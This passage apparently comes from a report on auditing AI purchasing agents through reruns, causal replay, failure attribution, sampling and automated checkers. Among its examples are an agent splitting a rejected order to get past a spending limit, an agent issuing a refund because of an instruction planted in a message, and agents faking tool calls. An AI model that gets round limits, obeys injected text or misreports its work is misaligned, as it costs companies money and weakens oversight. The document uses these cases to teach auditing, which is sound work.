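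In one case the trading record contained a negative price. All three runs quarantined the record, but only the first also called the tool that escalates a problem to a person. In purchasing, the equivalent would be three runs that all choose supplier B when only one asks for approval. An auditor who compared only the decisions would miss that difference.

Other differences may be harmless. On the compliance alerts, Sonnet 4 used the same set of tools in every run of all 50 cases but called them in the same sequence in only 44% of cases, so the runs differed only in the order or number of calls. Runs with the same tool sequence can also reach different decisions. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B repeated its tool sequence on 92% of the alerts but its decision on only 86%.

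These percentages measure unanimity, the share of cases on which every run agreed, and unanimity falls as the number of runs rises. Suppose each run independently gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The probability that *k* runs all agree is

0.9*ᵏ* + 0.1*ᵏ*,

which is 73% for three runs, 43% for eight and 12% for 20. The agent is equally consistent in all three calculations. In the study, hosted models had three runs per case and local models had eight. GPT-OSS 20B also repeated its decision on 84% of the data errors, but over eight runs, which is a harder test than Sonnet 4's three.

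The study is also limited by its synthetic cases and by its hosted models, which date from 2025 or earlier. When the software couldn't find a decision in a model's answer, it entered a default, which was "quarantine" for the data errors. The logs don't distinguish these defaults from real decisions, so some of the agreement may come from repeated reading failures. Similarly, if purchasing software picks the cheapest supplier whenever it can't read the model's answer, 20 matching reruns may all be reading failures.

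### Results with newer models

DFAH-Bench corrected several of these problems. In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 cases. The software no longer filled in default decisions, and it logged the arguments and results of each tool call. Exclusions for incomplete records left 570 of the 600 runs.

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
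|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

These figures are not comparable with the earlier 84% and 26%, which count only cases where every run agreed. These give the average share of runs that match the most common result, so a case where two of three runs agree counts as 67% instead of zero. By this measure, Sonnet 4's 84% becomes 94.7%, since two of three runs agreed in each of the remaining cases. Across both tasks, Sonnet 4 scored 94.3% for decisions and 73.3% for the sequence of tool names. Newer models therefore don't seem to repeat themselves more reliably, although the settings differed between the tests.

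The more detailed logs also showed differences in what the agents had found. In one case, Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and made the same decision in all three runs. But in one run it worded its search for earlier fixes slightly differently and found none, while in the other two it found an entry covering 50 similar cases. Similarly, a purchasing agent that searches for late deliveries under a misspelled supplier name could wrongly conclude that there were none.

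High agreement also doesn't show that the record is complete. Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from each of 48 run records. Agreement stayed at 100% because every record was incomplete in the same way. A check for required tools caught half of the deletions, while a comparison with a separate list of completed calls caught them all.

Agreement between reruns also does not show that a decision was right. In another part of the study, two programs that approve or block an agent's actions each judged 108 invented banking situations three times. The more consistent program had average agreement of 98.7%, compared with 93.1% for the other, but its verdicts matched the rules only 54.5% of the time, compared with 82.6%. In 46 situations, the more consistent program gave the same wrong verdict all three times. If the agent in the example order chose B in every rerun, the auditor would still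 have to judge whether paying $588 more was sensible.

### Agent bullwhip

An auditor may want to rerun a month of orders instead of a single order. This is harder because each order changes the stock that later orders depend on. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order or produce. Deliveries usually take two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Holding stock and leaving orders unfilled both cost money.

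The researchers replaced the four players with language-model agents and ran the 25-week game 30 times for each model. Customer demand, prompts and rules were the same in every run.

| Model | Average total cost | Highest total cost | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 2,103 | 52% |
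| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 406 | 26% |

Without special help, Qwen-3 4B's average cost was 77% below that of student teams who had played the same game. But its worst run cost almost twice its average, so a company that tested the system only once could misjudge how well it performs.

In the ordinary bullwhip effect, a small change in customer demand causes larger and larger swings in orders further up the supply chain. Agent bullwhip is the growth of differences between runs that have identical demand. Long and colleagues measure it with the variance of an order across runs. If *qᵣ*(*k*, *t*) is the order placed in run *r* by stage *k* of the chain in week *t*, then

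*σ*²(*k*, *t*) = Var*ᵣ*[*qᵣ*(*k*, *t*)].

The growth from one stage to the next is

Ψ(*k*, *t*) = *σ*²(*k*, *t*) / *σ*²(*k* − 1, *t*),

and agent bullwhip occurs when this ratio is above 1. Suppose that in week 15 of three runs the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 units, while the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12. The variances are 1 and 16, so the ratio is 16. Agent bullwhip can also occur over time within one stage, when *σ*²(*k*, *t* + 1) is larger than *σ*²(*k*, *t*).

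Both forms appeared with Qwen-3 4B. The distributor's and factory's orders varied most between runs and the retailer's hardly at all, and the differences grew as the weeks passed. The differences were still large when customers bought exactly four units every week, so changes in demand can't have caused them.

An auditor therefore needs to rerun each order separately, from the state stored for that order. For example, the first rerun might order 900 units where the agent ordered 980. If the auditor feeds that result into the next rerun, the model will start from a different stock level than the agent did, and later orders may drift further from the real ones. A rerun of the whole month can still show how widely the agents' costs might vary, but it can't check the individual orders.

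### Attempts to reduce the variation

To reduce variation between runs, Long and colleagues asked the model for 10 and then 100 answers for every order and used the most common one, but the runs still varied substantially. They conclude that the models lack a stable method for managing stock and make systematic mistakes, such as failing to count goods already on order. Voting repeats those mistakes, and it may also work less well for a quantity than for a choice between two suppliers, because the answers can spread over many numbers with no clear winner.

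Limiting each agent's budget to twice total customer demand worked better. It cut Qwen-3 4B's cost variation from 26% to 12% of the average and its highest cost by 45%. The limit stops an agent that has run out of stock from placing a huge order. The effect on average cost is less certain, since the paper reports a saving of 22% in one place and 3% in another.

Further training had a similar effect on variation. The researchers trained Qwen-3 4B on simulated games and rewarded orders that led to lower costs. The average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, the highest from 2,847 to 1,353, and the variation from 26% to 13%. The training pooled experience from all four stages. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each stage, using only that stage's costs, the results were worse than without training. Companies in a real supply chain may be unwilling to share the cost data that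 the pooled training needed.

These are small models in a simplified game, so the percentages don't predict how much a real company's orders would vary. But the budget result suggests that a spending limit, such as the $12,000 cap per order, could also make agents more predictable.

### Rerunning the example order

In the example order, only the choice of supplier needs a rerun, because the formula gives the same quantity every time.

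Suppose the auditor sends the stored context to the same model version 20 times, with the original settings and a dummy purchasing tool. The model chooses supplier B 17 times and supplier A three times. The observed share for B is 85%, but 20 runs are too few to establish the model's long-run rate precisely. The simplest way to calculate a 95% interval gives 69% to 101%, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

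[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

*p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.85 and *n* = 20, the interval is about 64% to 95%. If the auditor ran the model 200 times and got B 170 times, the interval would be narrower, at about 79% to 89%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the model is still the one that ran at 02:14. If the provider saved the first answer and returned it again, the 20 responses would amount to fewer than 20 independent runs.

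Even a perfect estimate would describe only the agent's tendency, not the one answer the model gave on the night of the order. The reruns therefore can't settle whether the record is correct. A model that chooses B 85% of the time will sometimes choose A, so the three reruns that chose A are consistent with a true record of B. The 17 that chose B are also consistent with a forged one, because a forger could have picked the more likely supplier. The evidence for what happened is the model's stored raw output, the protection of the log, and the purchase order that supplier B received.

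If the record shows that the agent chose B, but B never comes up in 20 reruns, the agent could still have chosen it, since the 95% Wilson interval for B's rate extends to 16%. But the auditor should then check whether the reruns used the right model and the full context, and whether anyone had altered the record.

The reruns are more useful for deciding whether the company should let this agent choose suppliers. At the forecast 25 sales a day, choosing A would leave the company without stock for about four days. If the model picks A in roughly one of seven such decisions, the company has a problem to fix, even though the agent chose B that night.

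## Finding the cause of a bad order

A rerun shows how often an agent makes a bad choice. To prevent the next one, the company has to know which step to fix, which often isn't the step that did the damage. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund call moves the money, but it only carries out the decision the agent made one step earlier.

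Sometimes the fault lies outside the run. In a test case from *TRACE* (2026), an agent routes supplier invoices using an instruction file. The file is out of date and lets invoices under $50,000 skip the procurement department, but company policy sets the threshold at $25,000. The agent sends a $45,000 invoice straight to accounts payable and ignores a field marking procurement's approval as pending. Rewriting the routing step would not help, because that step applied the threshold in the file.

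### Changing one input

The simplest way to test a cause is to change one recorded value, keep everything else the same, and rerun the decision. The table shows this test for the example order.

| Value changed | Result at 02:14 | Surplus stock | Daily limit for supplier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 980 units from B | Yes | Exceeded, at $21,360 |
| On order, from 0 to 800 | No order | No | Kept, at $9,600 |
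| Supplier, from B to A | 980 units from A | Yes | Kept, at $9,600 |
| B's new quote, from $12 to $11 | 980 units from B | Yes | Exceeded, at $20,380 |
| Reorder level, from 600 to 400 | No order | No | Kept, at $9,600 |

With the missing 800 units included, the inventory position is 1,220 and the rule orders nothing, so neither problem would have occurred without the feed delay. If the language model had chosen supplier A, the surplus would still have occurred, but the company would have stayed within its daily limit for B. An auditor therefore has to specify which bad outcome they are investigating before looking for its cause.

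A lower reorder level would also have prevented the order, though the level of 600 was not a mistake. The test finds every value that made a difference, including values the company set on purpose. To look for faults, the auditor should replace each value with the correct one, such as 800 for stock on order.

Testing one fault at a time can miss both when either alone would cause the same bad order. Suppose the formula's code also had a bug that made it ignore goods on order. Correcting only the feed would still give a position of 420 and an order for 980 units, and so would correcting only the code. The auditor has to correct both together to see their effect on the order.

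The changed record must also describe a situation that could have existed. Suppose an agent cancels a delivery by mistake and then buys a replacement. If the auditor deletes the cancellation from the agent's history but leaves the delivery cancelled in the ERP system, the agent continues from an impossible combination of history and system state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that measuring the full effect of such a mistake requires either restarting the agent from a point before the mistake or changing the history and the state of the systems together.

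### Causal Agent Replay

One changed answer proves little if the model might have answered differently anyway. Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, therefore compares the results of many runs. It represents a run as

*τ* = [*s*₀, (*a*₁, *o*₁), …, (*aₙ*, *oₙ*), *y*],

where *s*₀ is the starting state, *aₖ* is the action the model chose at step *k*, *oₖ* is the tool's response and *y* scores the outcome from 0 to 1. The tester decides what counts as bad. For order splitting, *y* could be 1 if the agent split an order to pass a limit and 0 otherwise.

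The software can make five kinds of change at a step: draw the model's action again, force a particular action, replace a tool's response, edit the history, or use another model from that step on. Replacing 0 on order with 800 is a change to a tool's response. To locate the deciding step, the software draws actions again:

1. It restores the state just before step *k*, with all earlier actions unchanged.
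2. The same model chooses an action for step *k* again.
3. The agent continues to the end, making new choices at every later step.
4. The software repeats this many times and calculates the share of bad outcomes.
5. It compares that share with the original outcome and calculates a confidence interval for the difference.
6. It does the same for every other step.

Take the agent that split its rejected $15,000 order in two. Redrawing each step after the rejection 100 times might give these results:

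| Step redrawn | Runs that end in a split order |
|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order limit | 30 of 100 |
| 2. Plan two smaller orders | 30 of 100 |
| 3. Place the first order | 100 of 100 |
| 4. Place the second order | 100 of 100 |

Looking up the limit (step 1) seems to matter as much as planning the split (step 2) only because every run restarted at step 1 also redraws the plan. Shah's rule is to take the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that is step 2, the last point at which a new choice could still have prevented the split. Redrawing the two steps that placed the orders changed nothing.

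The rule's answer can depend on the number of runs. If the agent abandons its plan at step 3 in 1% of runs, a test with 100 runs will probably show no clear effect there. A test with 10,000 runs would show one, and the rule would then select step 3, even though step 2 matters far more. An auditor can avoid this problem by deciding in advance how large an effect must be to count.

### Sharing the blame between steps

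Some failures happen only when two steps go wrong. Suppose an order is bad only if the agent misreads a delivery time and also skips the contract check, and each step goes wrong with probability *q* when redrawn. If the software redraws both steps, the probability of a bad order is *q*². If it keeps one bad action and redraws the other step, the probability is *q*. If it keeps both bad actions, the order is certain to be bad.

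Shapley values can divide a failure among steps just as they divide a model's output among its inputs. With two steps, each one's share averages what it adds when the software fixes it first and when it fixes it second:

*φ* = ½[(*q* − *q*²) + (1 − *q*)] = (1 − *q*²)/2.

Shah tested this on a synthetic three-step model in which the total effect, 1 − *q*², was 0.91. The correct shares are therefore 0.455 for each of the two steps that mattered and 0 for the third. The software estimated 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, with a total of 0.909. Redrawing one step at a time would have given 0.91 for the earlier step and 0.70 for the later one, which add up to far more than the total. In a separate synthetic test, the rule for single steps correctly identified the second of three steps as the deciding one.

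These tests show that the calculations work when the tester already knows the answer. Shah has not validated the method on live tools. The demonstrations use mock tools with reproducible results, and the paper excludes real tools with side effects, such as those that place orders.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. Redrawing each step of a 40-step run 100 times takes 4,000 partial runs. The number of combinations needed for exact Shapley values doubles with every added step, so Shah estimates the values from random samples. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, trained a small model to predict which events are worth testing. The model's top five choices included 93% of the events that a full test ranked highest, on kinds of trace it had not seen in training. Most of the traces came from public datasets for tasks such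 as question answering and arithmetic, so a company would have to check the predictions on its own purchasing runs.

### Checking the restored run

All these tests assume that the restored run starts from the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Causal Agent Replay recognises the need to measure whether it does but reports no figure. They tested their own snapshots at 24 points in a simulated task where tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at nine of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

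The snapshots had omitted the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, every copy matched the original. The mismatches never changed the final result, but a fixed program made the choices in this test, and a language model might have reacted differently. Before changing an input, an auditor should therefore restore the run, continue it unchanged and compare it with the record.

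*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests agents that handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock in a simulated online retailer. After a failed run, a second model reads the transcript and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, makes the change and lets the original agent continue five times. As a control, it also runs five continuations with the original action and subtracts their success rate from the rate with the replacement. Without this control, the second model would get credit for recoveries that would have happened anyway. When the researchers repeated the original action at a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

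Grok 4.7 did best of 13 models across 62 failures, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, though its lead could be due to chance. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step lowered its gain from 45.2 points to 28.1, which supports looking at earlier steps. A successful repair doesn't prove that the replaced step was the original cause, since a later action can sometimes undo an earlier mistake.

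### Asking a language model to find the faulty step

It takes much less work to give a language model the transcript and ask where the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to test this. It contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels and were unsure of 15% to 30% of them. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent but only 14.2% for naming the exact step.

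Newer models do better. *DoVer* (2025) reports around 20% for the exact step with GPT-5. In Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in 52.4% of short transcripts (nine steps on average). Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on long transcripts (29 steps on average), at 39.3%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long transcripts, in which case one more correct answer would add 3.6 points. Naming the agent was easier, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 82.1% of the long transcripts.

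An approximate answer can still save an auditor time by suggesting where to start testing. In *DeFA* (2026), models that read Who&When transcripts one step at a time identified the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases but came within three steps in about 60%.

Incomplete logs also limit what a reader can find. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be reliably attributed because the logs contain only the agents' outputs. On the paper's own set of 220 failures, adding each step's inputs and the system's configuration raised accuracy in identifying the exact step at fault from 17% to 30%. Letting the software rerun parts of the system raised it to 33%.

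Researchers also disagree about which step counts as the faulty one. Suppose a purchasing agent misreads a price and a checking agent fails to notice. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run, so they would blame the purchasing agent. Chen and colleagues would blame the checking agent, because the run was still recoverable until the checking agent missed the error. Two auditors could reach different findings from the same evidence unless they first agree on a definition.

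High scores on some newer benchmarks may not show that a tool can find the cause of a real failure. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures produced by inserting one error into successful runs, according to *ReCast* (2026). *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that such errors leave traces in the wording. For two of the agent systems, a simple word-based classifier that read each step in isolation found 95% to 100% of the errors. Models trained on the labels for one of these systems scored at least 99.7%, then lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning text after the error. A company that buys a diagnostic tool should therefore test it on failures from its own agents.

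### Records split between agents and companies

Tracing delegation back from the 02:14 order would not lead to the 02:08 order, because neither agent gave the other a task. Nian and colleagues suggest recovering a network of interactions when an outcome arises from joint behaviour. In purchasing, this network has to include shared resources, such as the item, the supplier and the daily limit, because only these connect the two orders.

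A shared identifier makes it easier to match records across companies. The replenishment agent could put its decision number, 8841, on the purchase order, and supplier B and the carrier could store it beside their own numbers. An auditor could then match the records without guessing from times and amounts, and each company would still keep its private data. Both parties to each exchange should also store the exact messages their agents sent. If the hashes of the two copies match, the companies at least agree on the wording.

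They may still disagree about its meaning. Suppose supplier B's agent wrote "ships in 5 days", the buyer's software stored this as delivery in 5 days, and the goods took 11 days to arrive. The buyer's decision record then contains a promise that B never made, and B's log contains the original message. But the misreading may not have affected the choice. At 25 sales a day, 420 units last almost 17 days, so B still delivered in time and A would not have. Rerunning the choice with 11 days instead of 5 would test this.

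The buyer can run that test alone, but it can't find out how B's agent would have replied to a different message. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, a method for cooperating agents. C3 keeps the conversation up to a certain point, tries different messages from one agent and measures the effect on the final result. When the agents belong to two companies, someone would need access to both agents, and B's instructions may contain the lowest price it would accept. An independent expert bound to secrecy could run the test if both companies agreed and had kept the necessary data.

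When a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor may hold the prompts and the model's raw outputs, while the company holds the stock data and the orders. Nian and colleagues add that people often copy agent outputs into reports, emails and ticketing systems, which strips away data about how the agents produced them. The law firm Foley & Lardner, in an article on Mondaq, advises manufacturers to write vendor contracts that require accessible decision logs and cooperation with audits. A general right to "logs" could get the company little more than a list of completed orders, so the contract should specify the fields, the format, the delivery deadline and how long access lasts after the contract ends.

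### When the log is missing

An auditor can sometimes work out part of a lost decision record from other documents. Suppose the only surviving documents are the purchase order for 980 units, the formula and the warehouse's stock records. An order for 980 means the formula used an inventory position of 420. The warehouse had 420 units on hand and no backorders, which suggests that the agent counted nothing on order. This evidence is weaker than a state snapshot, because a reading of 300 on hand and 120 on order would give the same total. The method also works only because a fixed formula set the quantity.

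If the company prepares in advance, auditors may also be able to trace text from language models to the agents that wrote it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes implicit execution tracing, in which each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of the words it generates. The changes are meant to preserve the quality of the text. An auditor with the keys can later search the text for the resulting patterns and estimate which agent wrote each passage.

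Nian and colleagues report that, in tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test, with all agent identifiers removed, its score fell to between 21.51% and 24.45%, while other methods scored 0% to 4.17%. If these scores are plain accuracy, the method did about as well as random guessing, which would be right 17% to 25% of the time with four to six agents. The other methods' much lower scores suggest that the measure is stricter than plain accuracy, but even so, most attributions failed.

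The patterns have to be present when the model generates the text, so a company can't add them after a dispute begins. They can show the sequence of passages in the final text but not which agents communicated with each other, and they can't establish whether an order complied with policy. They also suit emails better than purchase orders, because an order that contains only a supplier, a quantity and a price has almost no wording to analyse. *TRACE* (2026), a paper about watermarks for agents, explains that most of the signal disappears when software turns a model's text into a structured tool call.

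### From cause to legal responsibility

The late feed caused the surplus, but who should pay for it depends on what each party had agreed to do. Suppose an outside firm runs the feed under a contract that allows delays of up to 15 minutes. The 02:08 order took 12 minutes to appear, so the firm met the contract, and the fault lies with whoever let two agents buy the same item on data that could be 15 minutes old. If the contract allows only five minutes, the firm broke it, even though the causal test gives the same result.

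The law firm Foley & Lardner expects the cause of a failure to be hard to establish in such disputes. The failure may come from the model, the data, the configuration or a lack of oversight, and may involve the vendor, the IT department, data providers and the firm that connected the systems at once. Foley & Lardner recommends that contracts specify who must check the data and what happens when its quality falls below an agreed level.

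A company that proves the vendor was at fault may still recover little money. According to Foley & Lardner, standard contracts typically cap an AI vendor's liability at the fees the customer has paid, often one year's subscription. Many also exclude consequential damages (indirect losses), which may include surplus stock, express freight and lost production. Suppose a fault in a vendor's software causes 50 duplicate orders of $11,760 each, and the company later resells the goods at a 30% loss, losing $176,400. If the cap is one year's subscription of $40,000, the company could recover at most $40,000, and possibly nothing if the contract treats the loss as indirect.

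Foley & Lardner, which advises companies that use these agents, recommends that they negotiate higher liability caps, exceptions to the exclusion of indirect losses, compensation for third-party claims, and insurance. A vendor could reply that the customer sets the agent's spending limits and supplies much of its data. To answer that, the customer would need records showing that its limits and data were sound when the agent placed the orders.

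## Auditing more decisions than people can read

An auditor may need days to trace one bad order to its cause, and a large company's agents can place thousands more in the meantime. In a hypothetical case, agents place 2,000 orders an hour, and a delayed feed affects 0.5% of them, costing the company $4,000 per affected order. If the company notices after 30 hours, the agents have already placed 60,000 orders, 300 of them bad, and the loss is $1.2 million.

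If checking one order takes 15 minutes, checking all 60,000 takes 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of one person's work. Auditors normally read a sample instead.

### What a random sample finds

If a share *p* of the orders is bad and the auditor picks *n* orders at random, the chance of picking at least one bad order is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

With *p* = 0.005 and *n* = 60, this is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰, or about 26%. Nearly three times out of four, the auditor would read 60 good orders and find nothing wrong. For a chance *C* of finding at least one bad order, the sample size is

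*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

For 95% this gives 598 orders, or about 150 hours of reading. (The formula assumes that the auditor could pick the same order twice. Otherwise 595 are enough.)

If all 60 sampled orders are good, the error rate could still be almost 5% at 95% confidence, which would mean about 2,900 bad orders. A sample of 598 will probably reveal the problem but won't measure it precisely. It contains three bad orders on average, and the 95% Wilson interval for three in 598 runs from 0.17% to 1.46%. The auditor could report only that the loss is between $0.4 million and $3.5 million.

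### Errors that share a cause

One faulty configuration or feed can repeat the same error on every order it touches, so agents' errors often come in clusters. Suppose the company has 200 warehouses that each place 300 orders in the 30 hours, and all 300 bad orders come from one warehouse with a late feed. To save time, an auditor picks 10 warehouses at random and reads 60 orders from each. This sample has 600 orders, about as many as the formula requires, but there is only a 5% chance that it includes the bad warehouse.

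Statisticians describe this loss of information with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of orders read per group and *ρ* measures how alike the orders within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Here *m* is 60 and *ρ* is 1, so the design effect is 60, and the 600 orders are worth only 10 independent ones.

A random sample from the full list of 60,000 avoids this problem, but an auditor can still misread the result. Three bad orders among 598 may look like unrelated errors until someone notices that they came from the same warehouse. The 0.5% rate is also a poor guide to next month's, because repairing the feed would bring it to zero, while the same fault at all 200 warehouses could make almost every order bad.

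Clusters also distort comparisons between agents. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software projects. When they treated the tasks as independent, they found at least one false difference in 18.8% of trials. Allowing for the shared projects reduced this to 3.5%.

An auditor who expects errors to cluster by warehouse can read one order from each of the 200 warehouses. This takes 50 hours and is certain to include a bad order if every order at the bad warehouse is wrong. If only half are wrong, reading three orders from each warehouse would take 150 hours and have an 87.5% chance of including at least one bad order.

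### Running rules on every order

Software can check every order instead of a sample. To find the effects of a late feed, a rule could use the ERP system's log to recalculate the inventory position at the time of each order and compare it with the position the agent used. This would flag all 300 bad orders, while a rule that only compared each order with the $12,000 limit would flag none.

*Catch AP agent failures before payment* describes a small open-source tool of this kind for accounts payable (AP). It checks purchases for faults such as duplicate invoices, the wrong supplier or payment before the goods arrive. It caught all 36 critical faults planted in its test data and raised no false alarms on 12 clean purchases. The perfect score is unsurprising because the test cases come with the tool. Also, 12 clean purchases are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 20%.

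Rules find only the faults someone thought to look for, and only where the record contains the necessary fields. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted six types of fault in simulated customer-refund cases. Eight rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. In one of the missed types, the agent invented a promise in its reply, which none of the rules checked. In the other, the agent repeated an order lookup in place of a policy check. A stricter rule about the sequence of steps caught all 50 faults of this second type. But when a language model handled the cases itself, the stricter rule also flagged 27 of 47 runs that had passed the original eight.

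False alarms matter because bad orders are rare. If a rule catches all 300 bad orders but also flags 1% of the good ones, the auditor has 897 orders to read, and two thirds of them are fine. Reading them takes about 224 hours, which is longer than the random sample takes, but the auditor finds all the bad orders instead of about three.

### Other ways to narrow the search

When nobody knows which rule to write, the auditor can group orders by configuration and compare the groups before and after each change. If 2% of orders ended in a cancellation or return before a new prompt went live and 6% did afterwards, the prompt is worth investigating. This comparison misses faults that were there from the start and those that worsen slowly. It would also miss the late feed if the company grouped orders only by the agent's own configuration, which didn't change, so orders should also be grouped by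 data source and warehouse.

Auditors often weight a sample by value, so that a $12,000 order is 12 times as likely to be picked as a $1,000 one. Suppose the average order is worth $3,000 and the bad ones $11,760 each. If 0.5% of orders are bad, they make up almost 2% of spending, and 60 picks weighted by value have about a 70% chance of including one, compared with 26% when every order is equally likely to be picked. But an outdated feed can also make an agent buy too little and lose sales, and weighting by value makes these smaller orders less likely to be picked. If the bad orders averaged only $1,500, the chance would fall to 14%. Orders missing from the log can't be picked under either method.

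Process mining uses the time-stamped events that an ERP system stores from order to payment, the process called purchase-to-pay. The software groups these events by purchase and counts how many purchases followed each path. It might show that the company paid for 400 purchases before the warehouse recorded a delivery. But it would probably miss the example order, because both orders to supplier B could have followed the normal path. They look odd only if the software groups events by item, which reveals two orders for the same goods within six minutes.

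The method also depends on which events are in the log. The accounts-payable tool can read BPIC2019, a public log of purchase orders, and the tool's page describes a run on 1,000 cases. The log doesn't contain the full approval workflow, so the tool leaves its approval checks off unless the user supplies other evidence.

Finally, an auditor can closely read the cases already marked as unusual, such as rejected orders, human overrides and quick cancellations. There are usually few of them, and they tend to include order splitting because it often follows a rejection. But this review leaves out orders that no check rejected and no person questioned, and all 300 bad orders could be among those.

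### AI tools that read the logs

Language models can read traces much faster than people. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that helps a person review one long agent session. Ordinary code first copies the messages, tool calls and results into a fixed set of records. A language model then groups these records into steps and adds links between them, such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". The reviewer can start from the agent's conclusion and follow the links back to the evidence.

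In one of the two case studies, an agent added a function to a software library. After its first version passed the tests, the agent looked up how similar functions handle missing data, added a check and tested again. Its final report mentioned only one passing test run, but the links showed which test had covered which behaviour. In a purchase, similar links could connect the stated reason "Stock would run out before A could deliver" to the sales forecast and A's quote.

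Kim and colleagues did not measure how often the links are wrong. They acknowledge that the model's groups and links can be incomplete or mistaken, and call the result "an audit aid rather than a source of truth". Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that tests the complete chain from evidence to action, so a standard test for such tools may not exist yet.

Other tools judge a run without a person reading it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the automated quality check of a live food-and-drink ordering agent. In one batch of test conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring faults, of which the check had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the check had flagged nothing. The test conversations deliberately included many difficult cases, so the check might do better on conversations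 with ordinary customers.

The language model behind the check had written notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation, and the model filed 113 of those under "brand voice". Its form offered only two other categories, intent and personalisation. The pass-or-fail check did not use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a hard-coded rule, so a better model would not have fixed the problem. An auditor should take one known fault and follow it from the checker's notes to the report that people read.

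METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers roughly 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages left by about 1,200 agents. The researchers had AI agents read most of this material and spot-checked the results, but took a while to notice some of the AI readers' errors. They tested completeness by tracing 100 random messages back to the transcripts. They also estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked.

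### Checking the checker

Mohammadi's method for testing an AI checker is to plant known faults:

1. Take runs that are known to be correct and copy them.
2. Plant one fault in each copy, such as an outdated stock figure or a skipped sanctions check.
3. Run the checker on the originals and the copies.
4. Subtract the share of originals it flags from the share of faulty copies it flags.

The clean originals matter because a checker that flags everything also catches every fault. Mohammadi's smallest checker, an 8-billion-parameter model, flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 clean ones. A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs in four fault types that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the clean originals of those runs equally often, so it was not detecting the faults. A checker that sees only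 the finished purchase order would have the same difficulty with a late feed.

When the same 14-billion-parameter model received the whole run and had to check each step, it caught 86% of all faults and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. It still caught only nine of 50 invented promises, eight of which used the same sentence. Checking each run took about 10 seconds on one workstation, so a company with 2,000 similar runs an hour would need six workstations.

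A hundred clean runs are too few to rule out many false alarms in a population this large. Zero false alarms in 100 runs is consistent with a rate of up to 3.6%, or about 2,150 of the 59,700 good orders. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Mohammadi's step-by-step checker flagged 44 of 50 runs in which the planted fault was stopping too early. It flagged six of 13 runs in which a language model handled the cases and made the same kind of mistake itself.

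Once the auditor knows the checker's error rates, a standard formula can correct its count:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

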